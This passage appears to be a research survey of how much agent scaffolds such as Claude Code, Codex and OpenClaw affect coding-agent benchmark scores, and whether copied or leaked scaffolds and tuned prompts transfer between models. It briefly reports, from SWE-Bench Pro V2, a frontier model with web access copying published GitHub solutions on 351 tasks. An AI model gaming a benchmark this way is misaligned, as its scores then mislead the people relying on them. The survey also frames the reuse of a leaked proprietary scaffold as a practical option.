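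OpenAI's two strongest models did worse in Claude Code than in any other scaffold, so a rival with its own frontier model could get worse results by adopting it. The two open-weight models at the bottom of the table did better in Claude Code than in the other scaffolds. This is the best evidence that a copier can gain something from Claude Code, but the gain closes only a small part of the gap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was about 23 points behind Fable 5.2 in the other scaffolds and 19 behind in Claude Code.

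The gain is also specific to Claude Code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro had their lowest scores in OpenAI's Codex, about 7 points below their averages elsewhere, while Gemini 4 Carbon had its highest score there. Using a frontier lab's scaffold doesn't seem to have a general benefit.

Results from the restaurant task suggest that a scaffold can affect a score without affecting the main decision. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the answer did not name all the files it relied on. GPT-6.1 Sol made this mistake in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. Koc and colleagues require every criterion to pass, so a difference in how the model writes its final message can count as much as a wrong choice. Koc and several co-authors maintain OpenClaw, and GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks as well as attempting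 them. Neither potential bias obviously explains why OpenAI's models did badly in Claude Code.

### Does the lab's own model need it?

A copier who hopes to catch up by using a lab's native scaffold assumes that the scaffold gives the lab's own model much of its lead. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this assumption on 80 private coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's own agent software, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex software, and both also ran in deepagents, a scaffold that works with many providers' models.

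Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in its native scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents, a difference of −1.25 points with a 95% interval from −10.0 to +7.5. GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in its native scaffold, with an interval from −4.4 to +6.9. Neither result shows that the native scaffold is better, but the intervals are wide enough that it could be better by several points.

Arjmandi first ran 256 tasks once in each of the two native pairings. The final 80 are all 24 tasks that only one pairing solved, plus 28 that both solved and 28 that neither did. Tasks that only one pairing solved make up 30% of the final set but only 9% of the original suite, so the averages don't represent the suite as a whole.

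METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, made a similar comparison because people doubted results from its own simple scaffolds. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, in which the model proposes several actions and rates them before the scaffold carries one out.

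METR then resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is about even. Codex beat METR's Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant. METR suspected that Claude Code had run short of tokens, so it repeated that measurement with four times the token budget, but the preliminary result barely changed.

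METR acknowledges that these tasks may not have suited the native scaffolds. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, but METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though no user was present. METR also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI trained for coding, which might work better in Codex.

Some evidence does suggest that models perform better in their own developer's scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own. Better engineering may not explain all of that 9.5-point difference, because differences in web access could also affect scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark, reports that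 a frontier model with internet access copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. *Harness-Bench* also cites the AgencyBench study, which found that proprietary models do best in their developers' own agent software.

Some models probably do better on some tasks in their own lab's scaffold, and the advantage is likely to be larger for models fine-tuned in one particular scaffold. But Opus 5.5 solved 37 hard tasks with an 800-token preamble, which makes it unlikely that Claude Code supplies most of its ability to repair software.

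### How much of the variation comes from the model?

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on professional work, which more than 250 industry experts helped to design. According to Liu and Han's summary of the results, scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. This comparison slightly understates the relative effect of scaffolds, because a group of twelve usually covers a wider range than a group of five. If both groups were normally distributed with the same variance, the range for twelve would be about 1.4 times as wide. The observed ratio is 3.4, so the larger number of models explains only part of the difference. However, most pairings were run only once, and scores for Claude Opus 4.7 spanned 7.2 points across just three scaffolds.

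The contrast is bigger in ShellBench, where the models' averages range from 18.8% to 62.5% and the scaffolds' averages range from 42.9% to 45.2%. Arjmandi ran four models in deepagents, and their pass rates ranged from 19.7% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 54.4% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's score reflects trouble with finishing as well as weaker coding, because 30 of its 80 final attempts ended in agent errors and 29 reached the 20-minute time limit.

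*SWE-Bench Pro V2* seems at first to contradict all of this. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 repaired tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7%, the scaffold 0.3%, and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.4%. The remaining 65% was variation from run to run on particular tasks.

The model's share of the variance is small because the models were all strong and the tasks were mostly easy for them. Their average pass rates were about 96% for GLM-5.3, 97% for Kimi K3 and 89% for Inkling. If a fraction *p* of all attempts succeeds, the variance of the outcomes is *p*(1 − *p*). Here *p* is about 0.94, so the total variance is about 0.057. The variance between the three models' averages is about 0.0015, which is 2.6% of the total and close to the published figure.

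The same calculation gives a very different result for Qwen3.6 and Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. They solved about 23% and 81% of Liu and Han's hard set, so the variance between them is 0.082 out of a total of 0.250, or 33%. A variance share therefore depends on the models and tasks compared, and a copier can't use it to judge how much their own model matters. Even among the three similar models, the model explained about nine times as much variance as the scaffold.

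In the benchmark's main results, Kimi K3 came close to frontier labs' own models without using a frontier lab's scaffold. It solved 97.5% of the tasks in plain mini-SWE-agent, while GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% in Codex and Opus 5 solved 99.4% in Claude Code. The scores were close because Kimi K3 is a strong model and most of the tasks are now too easy to distinguish strong models from one another. But on the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved 88% and Opus 5 solved 98%.

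### Why no average difference doesn't mean no effect

Several of these studies found no significant difference between scaffolds, but they may have been too small to detect one. On Liu and Han's hard set, two runs give different results on about six tasks, and only those tasks can show which scaffold is better. If all six favour the same scaffold, the probability of a result that one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With five tasks it is about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold. A real difference of 13 points would therefore go undetected about half the time. On the larger set, the same test would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

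Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models on 50 tasks, once in each of three open-source scaffolds. Pass rates differed between any two scaffolds by 0 to 2 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 Plus and by 0 to 8 for MiniMax M2.5. The interval for the 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18. Each task is worth 2 points, and in four of the six model-scaffold pairings the study's failure counts include one or two fewer solved tasks than its pass rates imply. The study therefore provides only weak evidence about whether the scaffolds are equally good or differ.

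Arjmandi's average for Opus 4.8 is close to zero (−1.25 points) because two large effects nearly cancel when weighted by the number of tasks. On 61 repository tasks, which involve changing an existing code base, the native scaffold was 9.0 points behind deepagents. On 19 programming-contest problems, it was 23.7 points ahead. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, so the pattern may not hold up, and calls for a new study to test it. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern and solved every contest problem in both scaffolds.

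The same cancellation happens across models. OpenCode's losses with Qwen3.8-27B and gains with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash largely disappear in Liu and Han's averages. In ShellBench, most scaffold averages are almost identical, although some models' scores change by 10 points between scaffolds. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark, while opposing effects cancel in the totals. Liu and Han cite two studies in which scores differed by more than 20 points between scaffolds.

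Most people who copy a scaffold want to use it with one particular model, and an average over seven or twelve models doesn't show how that model will perform. On this evidence, a lab's scaffold is unlikely to close a large gap in ability, but it could still raise or lower the model's score by several points, and the only way to find out is to run the model in it.

### What the choice costs

Scaffolds can differ more in cost than in pass rate. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode. Over two runs, it solved 41 of 90 hard tasks in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, which is not a detectable gain. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Opus 5.5 cost almost the same in all three scaffolds, between $0.39 and $0.42 per attempt.

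Part of the difference comes from the text that a scaffold sends at every step. GLM-5.3-Flash took about 88 steps per task in Claude Code, so the 16,600-token preamble alone added roughly 1.5 million input tokens. The conversation history and the number of steps also matter, and both depend on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, so it used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, even though that scaffold has the shortest preamble. GLM's vendor also charges about 29% of the full input price for cached text, while DeepSeek's charges about 3%, so the same long history costs a copier much more with GLM.

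Published cost figures need checking because scaffolds report tokens in different ways. Arjmandi's original paper counted cached tokens twice for deepagents. In the corrected figures, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the native scaffold with Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. However, 58 attempts on the Anthropic account left no usage record, and the native scaffold could be the more expensive one for Opus, depending on which scaffold incurred that spending.

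Vats and Golev report a much larger gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source agent. Some of this gap is probably due to differences in token accounting, which Vats and Golev list as a possible cause. Their figures for Goose with Qwen 3.6 Plus work out to about 750 tokens per turn, which is very low for an agent that resends its history at every step.

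Dan and colleagues found a more believable twofold difference in token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. The scaffold made little difference to GLM-5.3, which used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every one.

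## When does the scaffold change results a great deal?

The scaffold makes a large difference when it lacks something the model or task needs. Most of the scaffolds compared so far were mature coding agents or simple loops that suited the benchmark, and their average pass rates were usually within a few points of each other. Tests that include less suitable scaffolds have found gaps of more than 20 points.

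### Gaps of more than 20 points

The May 2026 version of *Harness-Bench* ran eight models in six general-purpose scaffolds on 106 tasks, including office work, data analysis and software engineering. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted each task once. The nanobot scaffold averaged 76.2% across the models and OpenClaw averaged 52.4%, a gap of 23.8 points.

Each of these scores is the quality of the finished work multiplied by a mark for process, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives after reading the record of the attempt, so the scores are not pass rates. Work that is 80% right with a process mark of 90% scores 72%, and any breach of the security rules reduces the score to zero. The process mark is open to dispute, but it doesn't explain most of the gap, because the quality of the finished work alone differed by 21.6 points.

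The June 2026 version of *Claw-SWE-Bench* measured the pass rates of five scaffolds on the same 350 repair tasks in eight programming languages, with the same task prompt and a one-hour limit. It used two models, GLM 5.1 and the smaller, cheaper Qwen 3.6-flash.

| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.4% | 66.0% |
| Hermes Agent | 71.1% | 62.6% |
| ZeroClaw | 70.3% | 58.3% |
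| GenericAgent | 63.1% | 38.6% |
| nanobot | 60.9% | 47.4% |

Scores differed between scaffolds by up to 27.4 points with Qwen and 12.5 with GLM. Each figure comes from a single run, but reruns usually differ by far less than 27.4 points. For comparison, nine models running in OpenClaw scored between 48.6% and 78.0%, a spread of 29.4 points. Qwen in OpenClaw beat GLM in either GenericAgent or nanobot, so a better scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model.

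Most of the spread comes from the two worst scaffolds. The other three are within 3.1 points of each other with GLM and within 7.7 with Qwen. Replacing a bad scaffold with a good one can therefore improve results a lot, but the possible gain is much smaller if the existing scaffold is already decent.

The two benchmarks also rank the scaffolds in almost opposite orders. OpenClaw came last in *Harness-Bench* and first in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, while nanobot went from first to last or second-last. The benchmarks differed in both tasks and set-up. *Harness-Bench* used each scaffold's default configuration with only the necessary tools and permissions, while *Claw-SWE-Bench* wrote an adapter to connect each scaffold to its tests. A scaffold's rank on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on other work.

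The adapter had the largest effect. GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw solved 19.1% of the tasks with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. SWE-bench scores a patch, a text file that lists changes to the code in a strict format. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write this file in its final reply, and 69.1% of the patches failed to apply because of errors such as wrong line numbers. With the full adapter, the model edited the project's files and ordinary software produced the patch. Fewer than 1.5% of those patches failed to apply.

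The model could evidently repair many of these bugs all along. Of the roughly 108 patches that applied under the minimal adapter, 67 (62%) solved the task. The patch format may not explain the entire difference between the adapters, because these may have been easier tasks and the full adapter also changed the prompt and how the files were prepared. A copier could lose just as much performance when connecting a leaked scaffold to their own systems.

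*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) gives a smaller estimate of scaffolds' effect. It fitted a statistical model to the scores of eight models and four established scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, across many benchmarks. The range of the estimated model effects was 5.2 times that of the scaffold effects. However, the statistical model has no term for interactions between models and scaffolds, so a scaffold that helped one model and harmed another by the same amount would appear to have no effect.

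### When the history outgrows the context window

Comparisons of whole scaffolds can't show which part caused a difference. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold in which they could change one component at a time. They tested it with Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters).

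In their scaffold, an attempt without context management ends with an error once the history exceeds the context window. With a window of 32,000 tokens, this happened in 78.7% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified. The table compares the pass rate without context management with the average pass rate of four context management methods.

| Model | 32,000 tokens: without | 32,000 tokens: with | 128,000 tokens: without | 128,000 tokens: with |
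|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4% | 21.6% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4% | 41.8% | 40.2% | 44.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4% | 54.8% | 59.8% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 12.6% | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.7% |

Context management added 35.7 points on average with the small context window but only 2.7 with the large one. The stronger models gained the most. With the small window, Nemotron-3 550B gained about 48 points and the 30B model about 12. Both models ran out of space, but the larger one could have solved many more of its unfinished tasks.

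The scaffold's choice of method mattered much less. Replacing old tool outputs with short placeholders, summarising the history and combining the two all produced similar pass rates. Storing the removed outputs for the model to retrieve didn't help, because the models rarely retrieved anything. The combined method, which inserts placeholders first and summarises only if it has to, was the cheapest on average. Claude Code's leaked compaction follows the same order, so its design is worth copying, though a much simpler method would achieve most of the gain in pass rate.

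Some scaffolds let the model decide when to shorten its history. *CTXAgent* (2026) gave seven models tools to do this and ran them on identical tasks with and without the tools. Under the same instruction, some models never used the tools and others used them too often. Claude Opus 5.5 benefited most consistently. GPT-6.1 Sol also improved, but in long sessions it did better in Codex and OpenCode than in the scaffold built around these tools. A scaffold that decides in code when to shorten the history is probably a better choice for a copier, since it doesn't depend on their model judging its own context well.

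### Tools that don't suit the model

Fan and colleagues also removed the scaffold's tools for reading, editing and searching files, leaving only shell commands. This lowered the 30B model's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified from 25.2% to 10.2%. The model kept calling tools it had learned to use in training but no longer had. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 66% of its attempts ended after such a call.

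The largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, did better without the special tools. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.8% to 69.4%, and its cost per task fell by 53%, apparently because it could combine several operations in one command. With only the shell, Mistral's model fell from 68.6% to 45.4% on SWE-bench Verified but gained about 7 points on Terminal-Bench. It finished a third of its shell-only attempts on SWE-bench Verified without editing any file.

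The special tools also checked edits automatically, so Fan and colleagues were comparing two complete ways of working, and the effect isn't due to the tools' names and formats alone. But a leaked scaffold gives a copier the complete way of working, which may include tools that the copier's model has never learned to use or that hinder it.

### Information lost between steps

A model can lose track of a task even when its context window has plenty of space left. One remedy is a written plan. In the scaffold built by Fan and colleagues, the model can update a plan, and the scaffold adds the current version to every prompt.

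The plan nearly doubled the 30B model's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, from 13.6% to 25.2%. The share of attempts that ended before the model had edited anything fell from 68.6% to 27.8%. The two strongest models' pass rates fell slightly with the plan, by 2.0 and 0.4 points, but their costs fell by about 30%.

Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April 2026 describes a bug that caused a more damaging loss of information. From 26 March to 10 April, once a session had been idle for an hour, the scaffold repeatedly deleted Claude's old reasoning by setting the API to keep only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn could be lost.

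Anthropic didn't publish a score showing how much the bug hurt performance. It believes the bug also made users use up their usage limits faster, because deleting the reasoning interfered with prompt caching. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

Someone who ports a leaked scaffold to another model or programming language could easily introduce a similar fault. Benchmarks might not reveal it, since they usually start a new session for each task and don't leave it idle for an hour.

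### Checking and retrying

Many failures look preventable with a simple check. In *Harness-Bench*, 36.4% of failed attempts produced output in the wrong form, such as a data file with invalid syntax or missing rows. In 24.6%, a tool returned an error or rejected a command, and the agent didn't recover effectively. An attempt could have both problems. A scaffold can test whether a file is valid before accepting it, and it can return errors to the model with a request to try again.

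This is only indirect evidence that checking helps. Nanobot, the best scaffold in *Harness-Bench*, scored 91.7% on handling failures, and OpenClaw, the worst, scored 70.9%. But those scores count towards the overall score, and the study didn't add or remove checks to measure their effect. Liu and Han found no clear gain in OpenCode from another technique that had looked promising, which is to prompt the model to continue after its response is cut off, as Claude Code does.

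If a copier has a strong model, a scaffold with more rounds of checking may add more cost than accuracy. The plan in Fan and colleagues' scaffold saved money with the two strongest models, mainly because those models used fewer steps to check code they had already changed. Mistral's model took 23% fewer steps on SWE-bench Verified and lost only 0.4 points.

### Extra computation per task

A scaffold can also raise pass rates by getting the model to do more work. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Qwen 3.6-flash spent an average of 321 seconds on each task in GenericAgent and 636 in OpenClaw, where it produced more than twice as much text and had a pass rate 27.4 points higher. But in nanobot, the model produced even more text and solved only 47.4% of the tasks, so a token count doesn't show whether the extra work was useful.

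The other two changes in Anthropic's postmortem, the lower default effort and the limit on message length, made Claude do less work. Anthropic again gives no score for the lower effort. The length limit, which caused the 3% drop on one evaluation, was in use for only four days. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, but it also says this wordiness makes the model smarter on hard problems.

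None of the three problems came from a change to the model. Users saw what looked like a broad, inconsistent decline because each change affected a different share of Claude Code's traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic now evaluates every change to Claude Code's system prompt separately for each model and restricts model-specific instructions to the models they are meant for. A copied prompt may contain model-specific instructions, and the copier often can't tell which ones would help their own model.

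Scaffolds don't reliably improve as their developers add to them. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an adapted copy of Google's open-source scaffold Gemini CLI, with the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The pass rate did not improve statistically significantly, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Some early releases did better than their successors.

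With 50 tasks, the study could easily have missed a gain of a few points. It did find that releases with more new features tended to solve more tasks, at a higher cost. Changes to context management and to the code that communicates with the model were the most likely to accompany a drop in quality. The project's automatic checks missed all the specific drops that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented.

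Given these results, an old copy of a good scaffold may work about as well as the current version with the same model, and cost less to run. The results also suggest leaving context management unchanged unless the effect of a change can be measured.

### Which models and tasks should benefit most?

The evidence is mixed on whether weak models benefit most from a good scaffold. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Qwen's results varied more than twice as much as GLM's, and *Harness-Bench* found that stronger models tended to vary less between scaffolds. But other studies found large effects on strong models.

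*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The largest difference between scaffolds for any one model was 28 points, for a Claude Opus model on the harder questions. The results contradicted the preregistered prediction about which models would benefit most. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model tested gained more from more structured scaffolds than the other Anthropic models did. A multi-agent scaffold also beat a simple loop on these questions with Anthropic's models, but not with other companies' models.

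*SpatialBench* (2025) found a similarly large effect in analysing data on where genes are active in a tissue. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in Latch, a specialist scaffold. Latch and Claude Code helped mainly with tasks that required many steps and intermediate programming.

The component tests suggest why studies disagree about whether weak or strong models benefit more from a scaffold. Weak models benefit most when the scaffold supplies a way of working, such as a plan or a familiar set of tools. The 30B model gained 11.6 points from the plan on SWE-bench Verified, while the 550B model gained none. Strong models benefit most when the scaffold removes an obstacle that would stop any model, such as a full context window. Models of similar strength can also react differently to the same scaffold. In *When Agents Fail*, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview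 beat a MiniMax model on 45 SWE-bench tasks in Codex but lost to it in OpenCode.

The scaffold's effect also depends on the kind of task. In *Harness-Bench*, scores varied most between scaffolds in data analysis, tool use and software engineering, and least in office and business communication. A scaffold has few chances to lose a file or run out of context when the task is a short memo. But the established scaffolds that Liu and Han tested barely differed even on spreadsheet tasks.

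A copied scaffold should therefore help most if the copier's current one is poor and the tasks are long, with many tool calls and strict output requirements. A small model that often stops early or calls tools incorrectly could gain 10 points or more if the copied tools suit it. A strong model could gain even more if it keeps running out of context. In either case, the copier may not need a leak, because good general-purpose scaffolds such as OpenCode are free. A leaked specialist scaffold might be worth more. On *SpatialBench*, Opus 4.5 gained 13.6 points by moving from Claude Code to a scaffold made for the field.

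## Do prompts and scaffolds tuned for one model work on another?

A prompt or scaffold tuned for one model usually improves another model's performance, but less than one tuned for that second model would. In some pairings, it makes the second model perform worse. The best evidence comes from studies in which researchers tune prompts or scaffolds automatically for one model, then measure how they perform on another.

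### How automatic tuning works

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard loop for tuning a scaffold without changing the model's weights. The model attempts a set of tasks in the current scaffold. A proposer, which can be the same model or a stronger one, reads the trajectories and scores and suggests edits to the prompt, tools or code. The software runs each edited version on the same tasks and stores the results for the proposer to read in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the software selects the version with the highest score.

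Suppose a coding agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the proposer notices that many failed attempts ended before the agent had run any tests. The proposer adds an instruction to run them, and the loop keeps it because the score rises to 66. The proposer then adds a requirement to write a plan, and the loop drops it because the score falls to 64. The finished scaffold contains the corrections that this model needed on these tasks. Another model might run the tests without a reminder, and might have benefited from the plan.

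Prompt optimisers apply the same idea to the prompt alone. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares six of them. GEPA receives an explanation of each failure (for example, that a move was legal but missed the tactic) and uses it to rewrite the instructions. SIMBA compares a model's successful and failed attempts, then either writes a rule based on the difference or adds a successful attempt to the prompt as an example. The simplest optimiser only adds examples that the model has already solved.

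### The transfer ratio

A borrowed scaffold that adds 10 points sounds useful, but tuning on the recipient itself might have added 30. The transfer ratio compares the two gains:

transfer ratio = (score with borrowed version − starting score) ÷ (score with own version − starting score)

A ratio of 1 means the borrowed version works as well as one tuned on the recipient, and 0 means it gives no improvement. The ratio is negative if the borrowed version makes the recipient perform worse, and above 1 if it beats the version tuned on the recipient. The ratio is only useful when tuning on the recipient produces a clear gain. If that gain is close to zero, a difference of half a point can change the ratio from 1 to 5.

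### Chess prompts on other models

Lesort and colleagues tuned prompts on half of a set of 1,118 chess puzzles from Lichess and tested them on the other half. Eight models started with the same one-line instruction to find the best move. A ninth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, proposed prompt changes for the optimisers that need a model to do this. Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. The largest average gain was 7.6 points, which took Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from 26.3% to 33.9%. No optimiser raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average score.

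The next test tried the best prompt from each of seven models on all the others, in 49 pairings. The recipient's score rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Seven of the rises came from the prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, which helped every other model. Without that prompt, the count is 24 rises and 16 falls, which chance could easily produce.

DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most from Jev's prompt, going from 14.5% to 17.6%. The best optimiser run on DeepSeek reached an average of 16.3%, so the transferred prompt gained 3.1 points compared with 1.8, a transfer ratio of about 1.7. The ratio can exceed 1 because an optimiser finds only the best of the prompts it tries, and a much better prompt may exist for that model. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite lowered the scores of five of the seven other models, even though Flash Lite had gained the most from its own tuning.

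A difference between the two models may explain this. Jev picks its move from a list of legal ones instead of writing text, so it can't make an illegal move or get the answer format wrong. An optimiser can raise Jev's score only by improving its choice of moves, and advice about choosing moves should be useful to any model. Flash Lite's best prompts were about 78% worked examples, which may have suited that model in particular. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it rests on two prompts.

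For half of the models, the transfer ratio means little because prompts tuned for those models brought no significant gain. The study also doesn't establish whether the direction of transfer matters. Lesort and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts from small models helped larger ones and prompts from large models harmed smaller ones, but they saw this pattern in only a few of their own pairings.

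The tuned prompts made the models better at chess puzzles, but there is no good evidence that they made them better at chess in general. When three of the models played short stretches of real games with their tuned prompts, the average severity of their mistakes did not fall significantly.

### Why the same words affect models differently

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect uneven results. They asked whether researchers can use open models to explain closed ones. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, removed one sentence of the prompt at a time, and measured how much each removal shifted a model's preference between the two answers.

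Across pairs of models, one model's preferences between yes and no accounted for a median of 72% of the variation in the other's. The median was 45% for the effect of removing a sentence and only 17% for removing a single word. Two models can therefore agree on an answer while depending on different parts of the prompt. An optimiser keeps the wording that made a difference to one model, but the effect of a single word on that model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

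The gap between 0.72 and 0.45 is partly an artefact, because models that mostly answer correctly will agree with each other for that reason alone. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions with the same correct answer, most of the gap disappeared, and when they kept only questions that both models got right, it reversed. The low figure for single words is more relevant here. But the study tested reading of short passages, not tuned prompts, and it used older models such as GPT-4o.

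These results are compatible with scores rising in 31 of 49 pairings. A benchmark score measures only whether answers are right, so a prompt can raise the scores of two models even if they respond to different sentences in it. A long prompt of sound advice gives each model more to respond to.

### A scaffold that raised six other models

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result for scaffold transfer in *MemoHarness*. They tuned a scaffold with GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench, where it raised that model's pass rate by 8.4 points, and then ran six other models in it without further tuning. All six improved, with gains ranging from 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 to 23.3 for GLM-5 and averaging 10.0.

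The test used only 18 tasks, so one task is worth 5.6 points and GPT-4.1's gain amounts to less than one task. The consistency is more persuasive than any single figure. If the scaffold made no difference and each model were equally likely to rise or fall, all six would rise only once in 64 times. (That slightly overstates the evidence, because the six models attempted the same tasks.)

Huang and colleagues didn't tune a scaffold on any of the six recipient models, so the transfer ratio (the share of the gain from direct tuning that a transferred scaffold achieves) is unknown. GLM-5 started at 50%, so direct tuning could add at most 50 points. The 23 points it gained from the transferred scaffold could be nearly all that tuning can do for it, or only about half.

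Part of what transferred was probably information about the benchmark. The scaffold stores past attempts at the other 71 tasks in Terminal-Bench. For each new task, it looks up the most similar successes and failures and adjusts its settings accordingly. A record of what went wrong on a similar task could help almost any model. The tuned scaffold also helped GPT-5.3-Codex on some other benchmarks but made no difference on others. On SWE-bench Pro, the model's score rose from 70.6% to 76.5%.

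### Scaffolds tuned separately for each model

*MoHA* (Chao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes a scaffold tuned on each recipient model, which that comparison lacks. Its agents answer questions about long videos. One model, the planner, chooses which part of the video to examine, and another, the observer, describes that part. The planner also gives the final answer.

The starting scaffold only lets the planner search the video and request observations. Tuning can add five components: an overview of the whole video, a memory for evidence, a verification step before the answer, a model that reads on-screen text, and a model that transcribes speech. A language model reviews the failed attempts on 64 questions and recommends components. Tuning keeps a component only if it raises accuracy on 32 other questions by more than a set margin. The last stage sets the rate and size of the frames the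 observer receives.

The table shows accuracy on the long videos of Video-MME, a separate benchmark, with the transfer ratio in brackets.

| Planner | Start | Own scaffold | GPT-5.5's scaffold | Qwen3.5-27B's scaffold | Qwen3.5-9B's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.2% | 77.3% | – | 71.6% (0.49) | 67.7% (0.14) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 53.9% | 65.2% | 50.4% (−0.31) | – | 57.0% (0.27) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.8% | 51.1% | 41.9% (0.67) | 35.5% (0.45) | – |

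Qwen3.5-27B lost 3.5 points in the scaffold tuned for GPT-5.5 and gained 11.3 in the one tuned for itself, a ratio of about −0.31. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B gained 19.1 points in GPT-5.5's scaffold and 28.3 in its own, a ratio of 0.67. The six ratios average a little under 0.3.

Even so, five of the six borrowed scaffolds beat the starting one. MoHA and MemoHarness disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because in both a borrowed scaffold nearly always helped. MoHA also measured how much of the possible gain the recipient missed, which was more than two-thirds on average.

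The scaffolds' components seem to explain the two worked cases. The scaffold tuned for GPT-5.5 has a memory and speech transcription. Qwen3.5-9B's own scaffold has both, plus the overview. Qwen3.5-27B's scaffold has neither, and uses the overview and the verification step instead.

But the same reasoning fails when GPT-5.5 uses another model's scaffold. GPT-5.5 did better in Qwen3.5-27B's scaffold, which shares no components with GPT-5.5's own, than in Qwen3.5-9B's, which contains both of the components in GPT-5.5's own. Comparing components is evidently not a reliable way to predict whether a scaffold will suit a model.

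In tests of single components, the same component helped one model and hurt another. On the 32 validation questions, the verification step raised accuracy by 3.1 points for Qwen3.5-27B but lowered it by 21.9 for GPT-5.5 and 26.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. The overview raised accuracy by 21.9 points for Qwen3.5-27B and lowered it by 6.2 for GPT-5.5. The small effects mean little, since 3.1 points is a single question. The large ones also need caution, because GPT-5.5 lost accuracy from both components in validation yet gained 5.4 points on Video-MME from a scaffold that adds exactly those two.

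Chao and colleagues tested the equivalent of copying every feature of a leaked scaffold by switching on all five components at once. GPT-5.5 rose to 75.7%, nearly as high as in its own scaffold, but Qwen3.5-27B fell from 53.9% to 37.6%. They also tuned one scaffold on the failures of all three planners together. This scaffold gave GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B more than half the gain they got from their own scaffolds, but gave Qwen3.5-27B no gain.

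### Scaffolds that hold the answers

A scaffold that improves every model used with it seems to have capability of its own. To investigate where such gains come from, Ding and colleagues tested 25 combinations of three tuning methods, 11 models and four benchmarks, and found a significant gain on the tuning tasks in 21.

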